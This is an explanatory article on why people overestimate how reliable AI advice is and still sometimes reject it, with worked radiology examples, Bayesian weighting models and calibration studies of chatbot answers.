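# Overestimating the reliability of AI advice, with or without following it

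## What it means to overstate an AI's reliability without using its advice

Overestimating the reliability of AI advice means believing that an AI system gives correct recommendations more often than it does. People who make this mistake do not always follow the advice. Suppose Ana, a radiologist, reads chest scans alongside a program that labels each scan as showing pneumonia or not. She would guess that the program gets 85 scans in 100 right, but it gets 70 right. Whenever she and the program disagree, though, she keeps her own reading, because she believes that she gets 90 right.

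Refusals like Ana's also occur in experiments, but a refusal alone shows little about how reliable the person thinks the AI is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. In one published conversation, a participant keeps a wrong answer after the chatbot has correctly explained the right one. That participant may have thought the chatbot was unreliable, or may have thought it was reliable but trusted their own reasoning more. To tell which, researchers need to measure what participants believe as well as record what they do.

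As used here, advice leaves the decision with the person. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review that compares human and machine advisors, defines advice as communication about a future decision that is intended, or appears intended, to guide what the decision-maker does. The review excludes systems that act on their own. It also separates asking for advice from using it, so someone may rate a program highly and never open it.

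### Belief about the AI and the decision to use it

Actual reliability is the share of an AI's recommendations that are correct on a given task. Believed reliability is the share that a person thinks are correct. Overestimation means that believed reliability is higher than actual reliability, whatever the person then does. Believed own accuracy is the share of cases that a person thinks they would get right unaided. Reliance means following the advice, moving towards it or handing over the decision. Reliability is defined for a given task because people's opinion of an AI varies with the task. Baines and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a human advisor for naming the emotion on a face and an AI for working out a sum.

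Overestimation and use rest on different comparisons. To find out whether Ana overestimates the program, a researcher compares her belief about it with its record. To predict whether she will follow it, the researcher compares her belief about the program with her belief about herself. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, an experiment on spotting lies in written transcripts, put this into a small model. A correct answer pays 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected payoff equals the chance of being right. Write *r* for the AI's actual reliability, *b* for believed reliability and *s* for believed own accuracy. A person who does not know *r* switches to the AI's answer if *b* > *s*, keeps their own if *b* < *s*, and is indifferent if the two are equal. The actual reliability *r* has no place in the rule, and affects only how often the person turns out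 to be right after switching. (Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that people know their own accuracy. The rule works the same way if they merely think they do.)

Two colleagues of Ana's use the same program, which is right in 70 cases of 100.

| | Believed reliability of the AI | Actual reliability | Believed own accuracy | Error about the AI | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85 | 70 | 90 | 15 too high | Ignores it |
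| Ben | 85 | 70 | 60 | 15 too high | Follows it |
| Cara | 60 | 70 | 50 | 10 too low | Follows it |

Ana and Ben both overestimate the program, but only Ben follows it. Cara also follows it, although she underestimates it. An observer who recorded only who followed the program would group Ben with Cara and have no reason to suspect that Ana overestimates it. Whether people follow the program therefore does not show whether they overestimate it. Telling all three the true figure would not change what they do, because Ana would still prefer her 90 to the program's 70, and Ben and Cara would still prefer the program's 70 to their own 60 and 50.

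Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about their own accuracy affect whether they use an AI's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that people who overestimated their own performance relied significantly less on an AI than people who did not. The figures in the table are also averages, and confidence varies from one case to the next. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment recommendations, describes a clinician who followed the AI for a patient they felt "ambivalent" about, then flatly dismissed the dose it proposed for another. The clinician's general opinion of the system need not have changed between the two patients. Models of why belief and use diverge add further reasons, but comparing the AI's accuracy with their own is enough to lead people to overestimate the AI and still not use its advice.

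All of this assumes that someone can tell which recommendations were correct. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many real decisions offer no such standard. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The AI was right about which path was shorter, but there is no answer key for which path the hiker should have taken. The idea of overestimating reliability therefore applies to scans, quiz questions and forecasts that events later settle, but much less clearly to advice on what to do with one's life.

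### Measuring what people believe

The most direct method is to ask people for a numerical estimate of the AI's reliability. Bhattacharya and colleagues used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show of the 1950s in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants read five transcripts, guessed the real person in each, saw an AI's guesses and chose which to submit. They also estimated how many of the AI's five guesses were correct. An estimate of three meant that a participant believed the AI was 60 percent reliable. The researchers could compare this with the AI's actual accuracy because they had assembled three sets of guesses, with one, two or three of the five correct.

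People may answer carelessly when a wrong estimate has no consequences for them, so researchers sometimes pay for correct ones. In the main version of the experiment, participants received a flat fee and were asked in a closing questionnaire how many of the AI's five guesses were right. In another version, they gave their estimate before seeing any of the guesses and earned $1.50 if it was correct. The median estimate was three out of five in both versions, which was 40 percentage points too high for the AI that got only one right. This is mildly reassuring about unpaid answers, but payment and timing changed together, so their effects could have cancelled out, and each group in the paid version had only 30 people. Asking early also changed how often people later switched to the weakest AI's guesses, so measuring belief can change the behaviour that researchers want to compare it with.

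Measuring how accurate people believe their own guesses are requires a similar question. Participants in the same experiment stated their confidence in each guess from 0 to 100 percent, and a quadratic scoring rule set their payment at roughly one dollar minus the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct guess as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who states 90 percent earns about 99 cents if right and 19 cents if wrong. The rule rewards honesty because a person who thinks the chance of being right is 60 percent can expect 76 cents by saying so and only 67 cents by claiming 90. In the groups with the best AI, average confidence was about 60 percent, while participants' own guesses were correct about 37 percent of the time.

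Trust scales, another common tool, ask people how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable", often from 1 to 7. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. If Ana marks 6 out of 7, her score can't be compared directly with the program's 70 percent accuracy, because one person's 6 may mean that 75 percent of the labels are correct and another's that 95 percent are. Even a plain estimate of 85 percent is too high for a program that gets 70 percent right and too low for one that gets 95 percent right. A trust score with no accuracy benchmark therefore cannot show overestimation, however high it is. Trust scores can still show whether people notice differences in accuracy. Jones and colleagues set their chatbot's accuracy in the opening rounds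 at 0, 50 or 100 percent and collected ratings of it afterwards. A researcher can compare ratings across such groups to see whether people think better of the more accurate advisor.

### Measuring what people do

For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers usually measure how often people switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. The person answers, sees the AI's answer, and may then change their own. Recording the first answer matters because a final answer that matches the AI's may only mean that the two agreed from the start. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, defines the switch fraction as the proportion of cases in which participants changed their first answer to match the AI's. Raees and Papangelis divide by only the cases of initial disagreement. If a person and an AI disagree on 40 of 100 cases and the person switches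 on 20, the rate is 20 percent by the first definition and 50 percent by the second. Bhattacharya and colleagues count all transcripts, including those where the participant's first guess already matched the AI's. Their participants switched to the weakest AI's guesses on 22 percent of transcripts when they did not know its accuracy.

Some datasets don't include the answers people gave before seeing the AI's advice. For these, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method that uses a control group without AI. If 40 percent of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, and only 30 percent of the people who saw its advice do, then the advice reduced disagreement by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25 percent. The method gives only a group average, so it doesn't show whether the people who had the highest opinion of the AI were the ones its advice swayed.

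For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Someone guesses that a jar holds 200 beans, hears from an AI that it holds 300, and settles on 225. The weight of advice is the change in the person's answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice, here 25 ÷ 100, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the person kept their first answer, and 1 means they adopted the advice. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts the fraction.) The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and if it is calculated with absolute values, a move away from the advice, from 200 to 175, also gives 0.25. Averages can mislead too, since a mean of 0.5 may come from people who all went halfway or from a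 group in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, studied over 1,100 online workers and proposed a two-stage account in which people first decide whether to consider the advice, and then how much weight to give it.

Neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, meaning that the person followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a calculation that can be simplified to three yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on two of them, and the person follows it on two, so the reliance rate is two thirds. All three final answers are correct if the person rejects the wrong recommendation, but only one is correct if the person rejects a right one.

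Researchers have moved towards measures that take correctness into account. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty recorded the participant's answer before showing the advice, and 20 used lay participants. Thirteen reported over-reliance (following wrong advice), and eight reported under-reliance (neglecting correct advice). Ten used relative AI reliance, which is how often people changed to the right answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Nine used relative self-reliance, which is how often people kept their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong.

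The same behaviour can count as over-reliance in one study but not in another. Suppose Ben's first reading is wrong, the program makes the same mistake, and he leaves his answer as it is. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is over-reliance because he ended up agreeing with wrong advice. The newer appropriateness view excludes it because the advice may not have changed anything. Of the 22 studies, ten use the traditional view, ten use the appropriateness view, and two look at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Comparing over-reliance rates between studies therefore means little unless the reader knows how each team counted over-reliance.

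The review's list of subjective measures includes trust, confidence, usefulness, mental demand and enjoyment, but not participants' numerical estimates of how often the AI is right. Raees and Papangelis selected studies for their behavioural measures, so the list does not represent all research on opinions of AI. But it suggests that we cannot tell from much of the best work on reliance whether participants overestimated the AI.

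### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice without adequate checking. Ben may be prone to it, but following a wrong label after looking carefully at the scan would not count. Checking is hard to observe. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped suspending judgment. When accuracy earned them nothing, they answered more questions than people without the AI and got fewer right. The paper relates this to commission errors, an established term for accepting a recommendation despite evidence against it. The experiments did not record whether participants verified the advice elsewhere, so they are stronger evidence of harmful acceptance than of a failure to check.

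Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than the alternative. Whether Ana shows it depends on her actual accuracy, which the table does not give. If she reads 90 scans in 100 correctly, she is right to ignore a program that manages 70, and her inflated opinion of it does no harm. If she reads only 65 correctly, ignoring the program means five fewer correct readings in every 100. She is then averse to the program in the behavioural sense, even though she overestimates its accuracy by 15 points. A finding of algorithm aversion is therefore not evidence that people underestimate the machine.

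### Advice about whom to trust and how to decide

A first-order recommendation is advice on the answer itself, such as "This scan shows pneumonia." A higher-order recommendation is advice on how to reach the answer: whose judgment to trust, who should decide or what procedure to follow. People can accept or reject higher-order advice like any other advice, and can be just as mistaken about how often it is right.

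*Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a system that advises people on whose answer to trust by estimating, for each case, the chance that the person is right and the chance that the AI is right. One version of the interface shows both estimates and leaves the person to interpret them. Ana might learn that she has an 80 percent chance of being right on this scan and that the program has a 65 percent chance.

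An AI can advise on who should decide a case by abstaining, which means giving no recommendation. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), when the AI withholds a recommendation, the person's independent decision stands. The paper treats withholding as a recommendation of the person's own initial judgment. Delegation goes further by assigning the case to either the AI or the human to decide alone.

An AI giving advice on procedure could suggest that Benk and Sokol's hiker wait for the fog to clear or ask a more experienced hiker, without saying whether to go left or right. Benk and Sokol call this choice of strategy a second-order decision and place the setting of goals and alternatives one level higher. They argue for building such systems but do not report an experiment on how people respond to them.

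Few of these researchers use the term higher-order recommendation. They write instead about correctness likelihood, withholding advice or second-order strategies. The term covers all of these designs, though they work and perform differently. Actual reliability has to be defined more carefully for these recommendations than for readings of scans. If Ana and the program would both read a scan correctly, "trust Ana" and "trust the program" lead to the same right answer, so a researcher must decide whether to count such cases before measuring how often the advice was correct.

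## Why people who rate an AI highly may still reject its advice

Ana ignores the program because she thinks it is less accurate than she is, but someone may also overrule an AI that they consider the better judge. Emil, a fourth radiologist, is 75 percent sure that a scan shows pneumonia, but the program labels it clear. He believes that the program is right in 90 cases out of 100, though it is still right in only 70. If he went with whichever source he thought more accurate, he would accept the label. He might still refuse it because of how he combines the program's answer with his own, or because he expects trouble if he defers to a machine and turns out to be wrong. The feedback he gets may also keep his opinion of the program too high.

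### Giving the advice too little weight

Bayes' rule shows how much Emil should change his mind. His odds are 3 to 1 in favour of pneumonia, or 1 to 3 in favour of the program's answer, "clear". Suppose he thinks the program is 90 percent accurate both on clear scans and on scans with pneumonia. A label of "clear" is then nine times as likely if the scan is clear (90 percent) as if it shows pneumonia (10 percent). Multiplying his odds of 1/3 by this likelihood ratio of 9 gives odds of 3 to 1 for the program's answer, or 75 percent, so he should accept it.

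Grether's rule (1980) generalises Bayes' rule by raising the likelihood ratio to a power. A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power below 1 means that the person underweights the evidence. At a power of 0.3, the likelihood ratio of 9 shrinks to about 1.93, the odds that the program is right come to 0.64, and Emil gives its answer a 39 percent chance. He keeps his own reading, although his opinion of the program has not changed. He would do the same at any power below 0.5, because the ratio would shrink to less than 3 and could not outweigh his own odds of 3 to 1. At 0.3, he would have to believe that the program was right about 97.5 percent of the time before he would switch.

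Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, put a second power on the person's own information. Written with believed reliability *b* and the person's confidence in their own answer *s*, the rule becomes:

odds on the AI's answer = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)]^*w* ÷ [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)]^*v*

Here *w* is the weight on the AI's advice and *v* is the weight on one's own information. If the weights are equal, the person accepts the advice whenever *b* is greater than *s*, and this simple comparison explains Ana's case. Halving both weights would make Emil less sure but would not change his choice. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when *w* is smaller than *v*, and automation bias when *w* is larger. Because they define automation bias only by the weights, someone who carefully checks every recommendation could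 still show it.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports estimates of these weights for two groups. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own information 0.87, while members of the public who checked whether statements were true gave 0.8 and 1.6. Suppose a person's own evidence warrants 75 percent confidence in one answer, and the AI's assessment warrants 90 percent confidence in the other. The radiologists' weights would give the AI's answer a probability of 41 percent, and the fact-checkers' weights would give it 50 percent. Both groups gave their own information too much weight relative to the AI's, but the radiologists did so by discounting the AI, while the fact-checkers mainly overrated their own information. Without the AI, evidence that warranted 75 percent confidence would have left the fact-checkers about 85 percent sure.

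For each statement, the fact-checkers saw a probability that it was true, which the researchers derived from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. GPT-4o alone classified 73.3 percent of statements correctly. The fact-checkers classified 68.9 percent correctly without it and 72.3 percent with it, about a point less than if they had copied its answers. To find out why, the researchers used the statements that the fact-checkers judged without the AI to estimate how strong their private evidence was. They assumed that stronger private evidence always leads to a higher final probability. This let them match each percentile of private evidence with the same percentile of final answers, such as the 30th with the 30th, and work out how strongly the answers responded to the private evidence and to the AI's probability.

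Correcting participants' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their response to the AI would have raised it by 0.1. The calculation assumes that everyone combines information in the same way, and the researchers did not pre-register it. They suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This explanation is still a guess, because the two experiments also differed in task, AI and method.

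Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists gave the AI low weight because they combined the information badly or because they misjudged how informative its predictions were. These explanations are hard to tell apart because applying a power of 0.3 to a believed reliability of 90 percent has the same effect as giving full weight to a believed reliability of 66 percent. Emil would reject the label either way, but he overestimates the program only if he believes it is 90 percent reliable.

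Overestimating a program's reliability can also hide how little weight a person gives its advice. If a researcher calculated Emil's weight from the program's actual record of 70 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 7/3 instead of 9, and the estimated power would be 0.78 instead of 0.3. Emil would seem to undervalue the program slightly, when in fact he greatly overestimates it and then largely disregards it. Because the two errors almost cancel, he gives the program's answer a 39 percent chance of being right, close to the 44 percent it would get from someone who knew the true figure and gave it full weight. That person would reject the answer too.

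### Treating shared evidence as new

So far, Emil has treated the program's label as independent evidence, but he and the program use the same X-ray, so one faint shadow could lead both to the wrong answer. Agarwal and colleagues call ignoring this dependence "signal dependence neglect." The right correction depends on what information each has already used. If the program has used everything Emil noticed and more, his own impression adds nothing, and he should put the chance that its answer is right at 90 percent. If he has already used everything the program relies on, he should ignore its label and stay at 25 percent. Treating the two as independent gives 75 percent in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

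Dependence neglect does not make people generally reject advice, but it can be distinguished from underweighting. Someone who only underweights the AI adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough, so access to the AI still improves their decisions, according to a theoretical analysis by Agarwal and colleagues. Someone who neglects dependence can adjust too far, and may do worse on some cases with the AI than without it. The model that best fits the radiologists' answers includes both errors.

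Underweighting on its own predicts that Emil's confidence changes a little every time he gets advice. Any power above zero shifts the odds, and at a power of 0.3 his confidence in pneumonia falls from 75 to 61 percent, even though he keeps his reading. It would count against the theory if many people's confidence did not change at all, or if a group of people switched to the AI's answer every time they rated its accuracy above their confidence in their own answer.

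### Deciding whether to use the advice at all

In experiments, people often don't change their answers at all after seeing an AI's advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed a two-stage activation-integration model, in which people first decide whether to change their answer (activation) and then how far to move it (integration).

Each participant judged 32 items of one kind: the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, or whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one label to "definitely" the other, saw advice, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a computer icon and others with a human icon, but the advice was otherwise the same. It came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts added. The researchers told everyone that the advice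 was 80 percent accurate and gave no feedback. They counted participants as activated if they moved the slider by at least the width of its knob, which was 3.5 percent of the scale.

| Task | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy of the advice | Answers moved, AI label | Answers moved, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 65.7% | 76.6% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Cities | 72.5% | 80.5% | 54.5% | 48.2% |
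| Sarcasm | 73.1% | 78.9% | 34.0% | 39.8% |
| Income | 70.5% | 73.4% | 47.5% | 41.8% |

On average, participants thought an AI would beat the average person at judging paintings, cities and incomes, and on those tasks they changed their answers more often when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. For sarcasm they favoured humans, and changed their answers more often when the advice was labelled as human. When they did change an answer, the size of the change did not differ significantly between the labels. In regressions, a rise of one standard deviation in a participant's opinion of the source increased the odds of a change by about 28 percent but had no detectable effect on its size. A rise of one standard deviation in the participant's confidence in their first answer cut the odds of a change by about 44 percent. Someone can therefore think highly of an AI and still disregard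 its advice when they feel sure of their own answer.

The experiments do not show how many participants overestimated the advice. In the opinion question, participants judged only whether the AI or the average person would do better, and they might have rated the AI above the average person but below themselves. In three of the four tasks, the advice was less accurate than the stated 80 percent, so anyone who believed that figure slightly overestimated the advice, but nobody checked whether participants believed it. Participants who kept their original answer were also not always rejecting the advice. They were much less likely to change their answer when the advice agreed with it, and someone already at the end of the slider could not move any further.

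The link between people's opinion of a source and whether they adjust their answers after seeing its advice is less secure than the main results suggest. It held among about 200 participants in the United Kingdom, but was weaker and not statistically significant among about 200 in Asia. In a repeat of the painting task with a stated accuracy of 65 or 95 percent, opinion of the source had almost no relationship with adjusting answers in the 65 percent group and a negative one in the 95 percent group. In another test, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions. The advice was 83 percent accurate and the dermatologists about 68 percent, yet they adjusted their answers on only about 30 percent of images, whichever label they saw. More experienced dermatologists did so less often. The relationship with their opinion of the source was again negative, but the estimate was far too imprecise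 to be strong evidence.

Underweighting can also look like a refusal to consider advice. Someone who is 98 percent sure and gives a 90 percent reliable AI a power of 0.3 should move by less than two percentage points, which is too little to count as movement under the researchers' threshold. It is easier to tell the two explanations apart in moderately confident people. Underweighting predicts that Emil, at 75 percent, shifts by about 14 points, so if many people like him didn't move at all, that would be good evidence for a separate first stage.

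### When disagreeing has a cost of its own

Underweighting and the activation-integration model both concern how advice changes what a person thinks. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) adds the possibility that a recommendation changes what the person wants. In its model, someone who makes a mistake by going against the algorithm suffers more than someone who makes the same mistake while following its recommendation.

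Their main example is a judge who must jail or release a defendant. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble carries a loss of *c*₁, and releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear carries a loss of *c*₂. If the chance of trouble is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × *c*₂ for release and (1 − *p*) × *c*₁ for jail. The judge should therefore release the defendant when *p* is no higher than *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂), which is 25 percent if *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 3.

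Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge suffers an extra loss of Δ if they release the defendant and it goes wrong. The threshold falls to *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ), which is about 17 percent if Δ is 2. A judge who still puts the risk at 20 percent after taking the recommendation into account would normally release the defendant, but now jails them, following advice the judge does not believe.

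McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people may follow an algorithm's recommendation even if they have a low opinion of it. Overruling the algorithm may trigger an audit or a public backlash. People may also treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more keenly than gains. In either case, judges could often follow an algorithm they think poorly of.

Emil does the reverse and rejects advice that he rates highly. Preferences could explain this only if mistakes made by deferring to the machine carried an extra penalty. A doctor might expect "the computer told me to" to be a poor defence. McLaughlin and Spiess's main model includes only penalties for deviating from the recommendation, but the same algebra works for a penalty on deferring. If jailing a harmless defendant on the algorithm's recommendation carries an extra penalty of 2, the threshold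 for jailing rises from 25 to 50 percent. A judge who puts the risk at 40 percent then rejects the recommendation and releases a defendant they would otherwise have jailed.

Both versions predict that people's choices won't match their stated beliefs. To test this, a researcher could ask judges privately how much risk they see in each case, and use cases without a recommendation to find the risk level at which each judge normally switches from release to jail. If that level stayed the same once the algorithm made recommendations, the result would count heavily against the theory. The theory would have strong support if the level shifted, then shifted back when the court stopped auditing disagreements.

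### When people cannot see whether the AI was right

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically how experience can fail to correct a person's opinion of a machine. This could explain why an inflated belief would last, which the explanations above do not. Emil, for example, could go through hundreds of scans without noticing that the program is right less often than he thought.

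In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor decides in a series of cases whether to perform a biopsy. She has her own reading and a machine's, and does not know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. After each biopsy, she sees whether the patient needed it and updates her opinion of the machine by Bayes' rule. If she does not perform one, she does not find out, so her opinion stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias. She performs biopsies only on the lesions the machine flags if she thinks well enough of it, and goes by her own reading if she thinks poorly enough of it.

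Suppose a better machine would flag 90 percent of the lesions that need a biopsy and 10 percent of those that do not, while a worse machine would flag 70 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. The doctor's own accuracy lies in between. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.29, and each false alarm halves those odds.

Suppose that the machine is in fact better, that 10 lesions in 100 need a biopsy, and that the doctor has started to follow the machine. In 100 cases she will see about 9 correct flags and 9 false alarms. Together these would cut her odds that the machine is better to about a fiftieth of what they were, so she starts to overrule it well before the hundredth case. Once she goes by her own reading, she also biopsies lesions that the machine passed as harmless, and finds that it was usually right about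 those. Her opinion of it recovers, she follows it again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends when cases that call for action are rare enough, which with these numbers means about 23 percent or less of all cases.

When lesions that need a biopsy are common, a doctor can make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that a worse machine is better than she is. If 60 lesions in 100 need a biopsy, a doctor who follows the machine sees about 42 correct flags and 8 false alarms, and her odds that it is better rise about 150-fold. With these numbers, the mistake becomes possible when about 44 percent of lesions need a biopsy, though she may still reach the right conclusion.

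In both situations, the doctor goes wrong because she ignores the cases without a biopsy. When 10 lesions in 100 need one, a better machine leaves about 82 unflagged and a worse machine about 75, so a high count of unflagged lesions is evidence that the machine is better. When 60 in 100 need one, the better machine leaves about 42 unflagged and the worse machine about 50, so a high count is evidence that the machine is worse. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that she would learn the truth if she took proper account of the cases without a biopsy or saw the outcome of every case. ESMT Berlin (2023), the authors' business school, presented the research as evidence that people may overrule an algorithm without inherently mistrusting machines. But mistrust can make matters worse. In a variant of the model, a doctor who reacts strongly enough to the machine's visible errors ends up certain that a better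 machine is worse.

The model does not produce Emil directly, because a doctor who wrongly believes that the machine is better follows it. A doctor who always went by her own reading would eventually learn the truth, because her biopsies would test the machine on lesions it passed as well as lesions it flagged. But she learns less from some ways of overruling it than from others. If the machine advises against a biopsy and she performs one, she finds out which of them was right. If it advises a biopsy and she doesn't perform one, any false alarm goes undetected. An inflated opinion of the machine could therefore survive in someone who overrules it mostly by not acting, but their reason for overruling it must come from outside the model.

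Researchers could easily test this part of the explanation by showing a random half of users the outcome of every case, including those on which they did not act. If missing feedback keeps users' opinions of the AI too high, this group's estimates should move towards the AI's actual record while the other group's remain too high. If both groups stayed equally wrong, something other than missing feedback would be the cause.

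### Which observations would separate the explanations

People may overestimate an AI's reliability and still reject its advice because they underweight advice, never consider it, fear blame for deferring to a machine, or, like Ana, believe they are even more accurate. Ana's reason is the easiest to detect because it shows in what she says about herself and the program before any advice arrives. Emil rates the program above his own answer but rejects its advice anyway. For someone like him, the most useful extra question is how likely he thinks the program's answer is after he has seen it, compared with the 25 percent he started at.

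| Why Emil keeps his reading | Chance he then gives the program's answer | What should make him switch |
|---|---|---|
| He underweights the advice (power of 0.3) | 39% | A much higher opinion of the program |
| He never considers the advice | 25% | Less confidence in his first reading |
| He fears blame for deferring to a machine | 75% | Protection from that blame |

A group average could mislead here, as it can with the weight of advice. If 72 people in 100 ignored the label and stayed at 25 percent, while the other 28 gave it full weight and moved to 75, the average would be 39 percent, even though nobody had given the advice only partial weight.

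## Experiments on how reliable people think AI is

Ana has to choose between the program's reading and her own, and that choice may affect her opinion of the program. Researchers can remove this influence by asking people to judge an AI without making a decision of their own. Such experiments have found that people still overestimate AI. The size of the error depends heavily on the questions, though, and people who overestimate an AI on easy problems may underestimate it on hard ones.

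### Judging whether a chatbot's answers are right

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI and Google released between 2022 and 2024. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test ranging from high-school subjects to professional exams, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For 122 participants, the models explained their answers in their usual style. The other 179 saw explanations that varied in length and wording.

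The researchers measured how far off the estimates were by sorting them into bands and comparing the average estimate in each band with the share of those answers that were correct. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Suppose a participant gives 60 answers a 90 percent chance of being right and 40 answers a 50 percent chance. If 60 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second are correct, the gaps are 30 and 5 points, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points. Overestimates and underestimates count equally, so the error would also be 20 points if 55 percent of the second group were correct.

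| Model | Correct on the questions used | Correct on the wider pool | Participants' calibration error | Model's own calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 63% | 26 points | 10 points |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 51% | 29 points | 15 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 85% | 17 points | 14 points |

The last column uses the probability each model internally assigned to its answer, which participants never saw. On the multiple-choice questions, participants were much further off than the models, mostly because their estimates were too high. With GPT-4o mini, they were only slightly further off than the model. A separate measure of overconfidence alone was less than half as large for GPT-4o mini as for the other two models.

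Part of the error may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted answers with low internal probabilities as well as high ones, so they included more questions that the models often got wrong than a random draw would have. Someone who knew that GPT-4o mini got 85 percent of the wider pool right, and gave that figure every time, would have had a calibration error of 22 points, worse than the participants' 17. Participants may therefore have overestimated GPT-4o mini only because they did not realise how hard the questions were for it. The choice of questions cannot explain the result for PaLM 2, which did about as badly on the wider pool. For GPT-3.5, it could account for about 8 of the 26 points.

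Participants also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, participants gave the right one a higher probability about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants who thought they knew a topic well did no better than the rest. A person could therefore correctly judge a model's overall accuracy and still not know which of its answers to accept.

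### Length and wording as signs of reliability

Participants who did not know the subject could judge the answers by little except how the explanations were written. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had each model produce nine versions of its explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

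Participants thought an answer was more likely to be right when it came with a longer explanation, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with nine-word versions, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference between the two.

Stated confidence also strongly affected participants' estimates, which were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". But the researchers had asked the model to explain why it was unsure, so the explanations differed in content as well as tone. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, one of GPT-3.5's unsure explanations included a mistaken doubt about which way the carts would move. Another ended with a different answer from the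 one it was supposed to explain. Participants may have reacted to poor arguments as well as to hedging.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why chatbots' explanations sound surer than their internal probabilities warrant. One is that developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that a model writes its explanation after its answer is determined, so it may just produce text that fits the answer. The researchers did not test either guess. They also did not isolate the effect of fluency, which would require comparing explanations that have the same length and stated confidence and differ only in how smoothly they read.

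Since people respond to wording, their estimates should improve if the wording matches the model's internal probability. To check this, the researchers reanalyzed only those judgments they had already collected in which the two matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept "I am not sure" at internal probabilities up to 65 percent, "I am somewhat sure" from there to 75 percent, and "I am sure" above that. Among the matching judgments, calibration error was 15 points for GPT-3.5, about 23 for PaLM 2 and 11 for GPT-4o mini. Participants ranked right answers above wrong ones 65 to 69 percent of the time.

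These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 20 points, which is still better than 26. No participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently followed its internal probabilities, and people might pay more attention to hedging once they learned that it was informative.

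### Judging how confident an AI is

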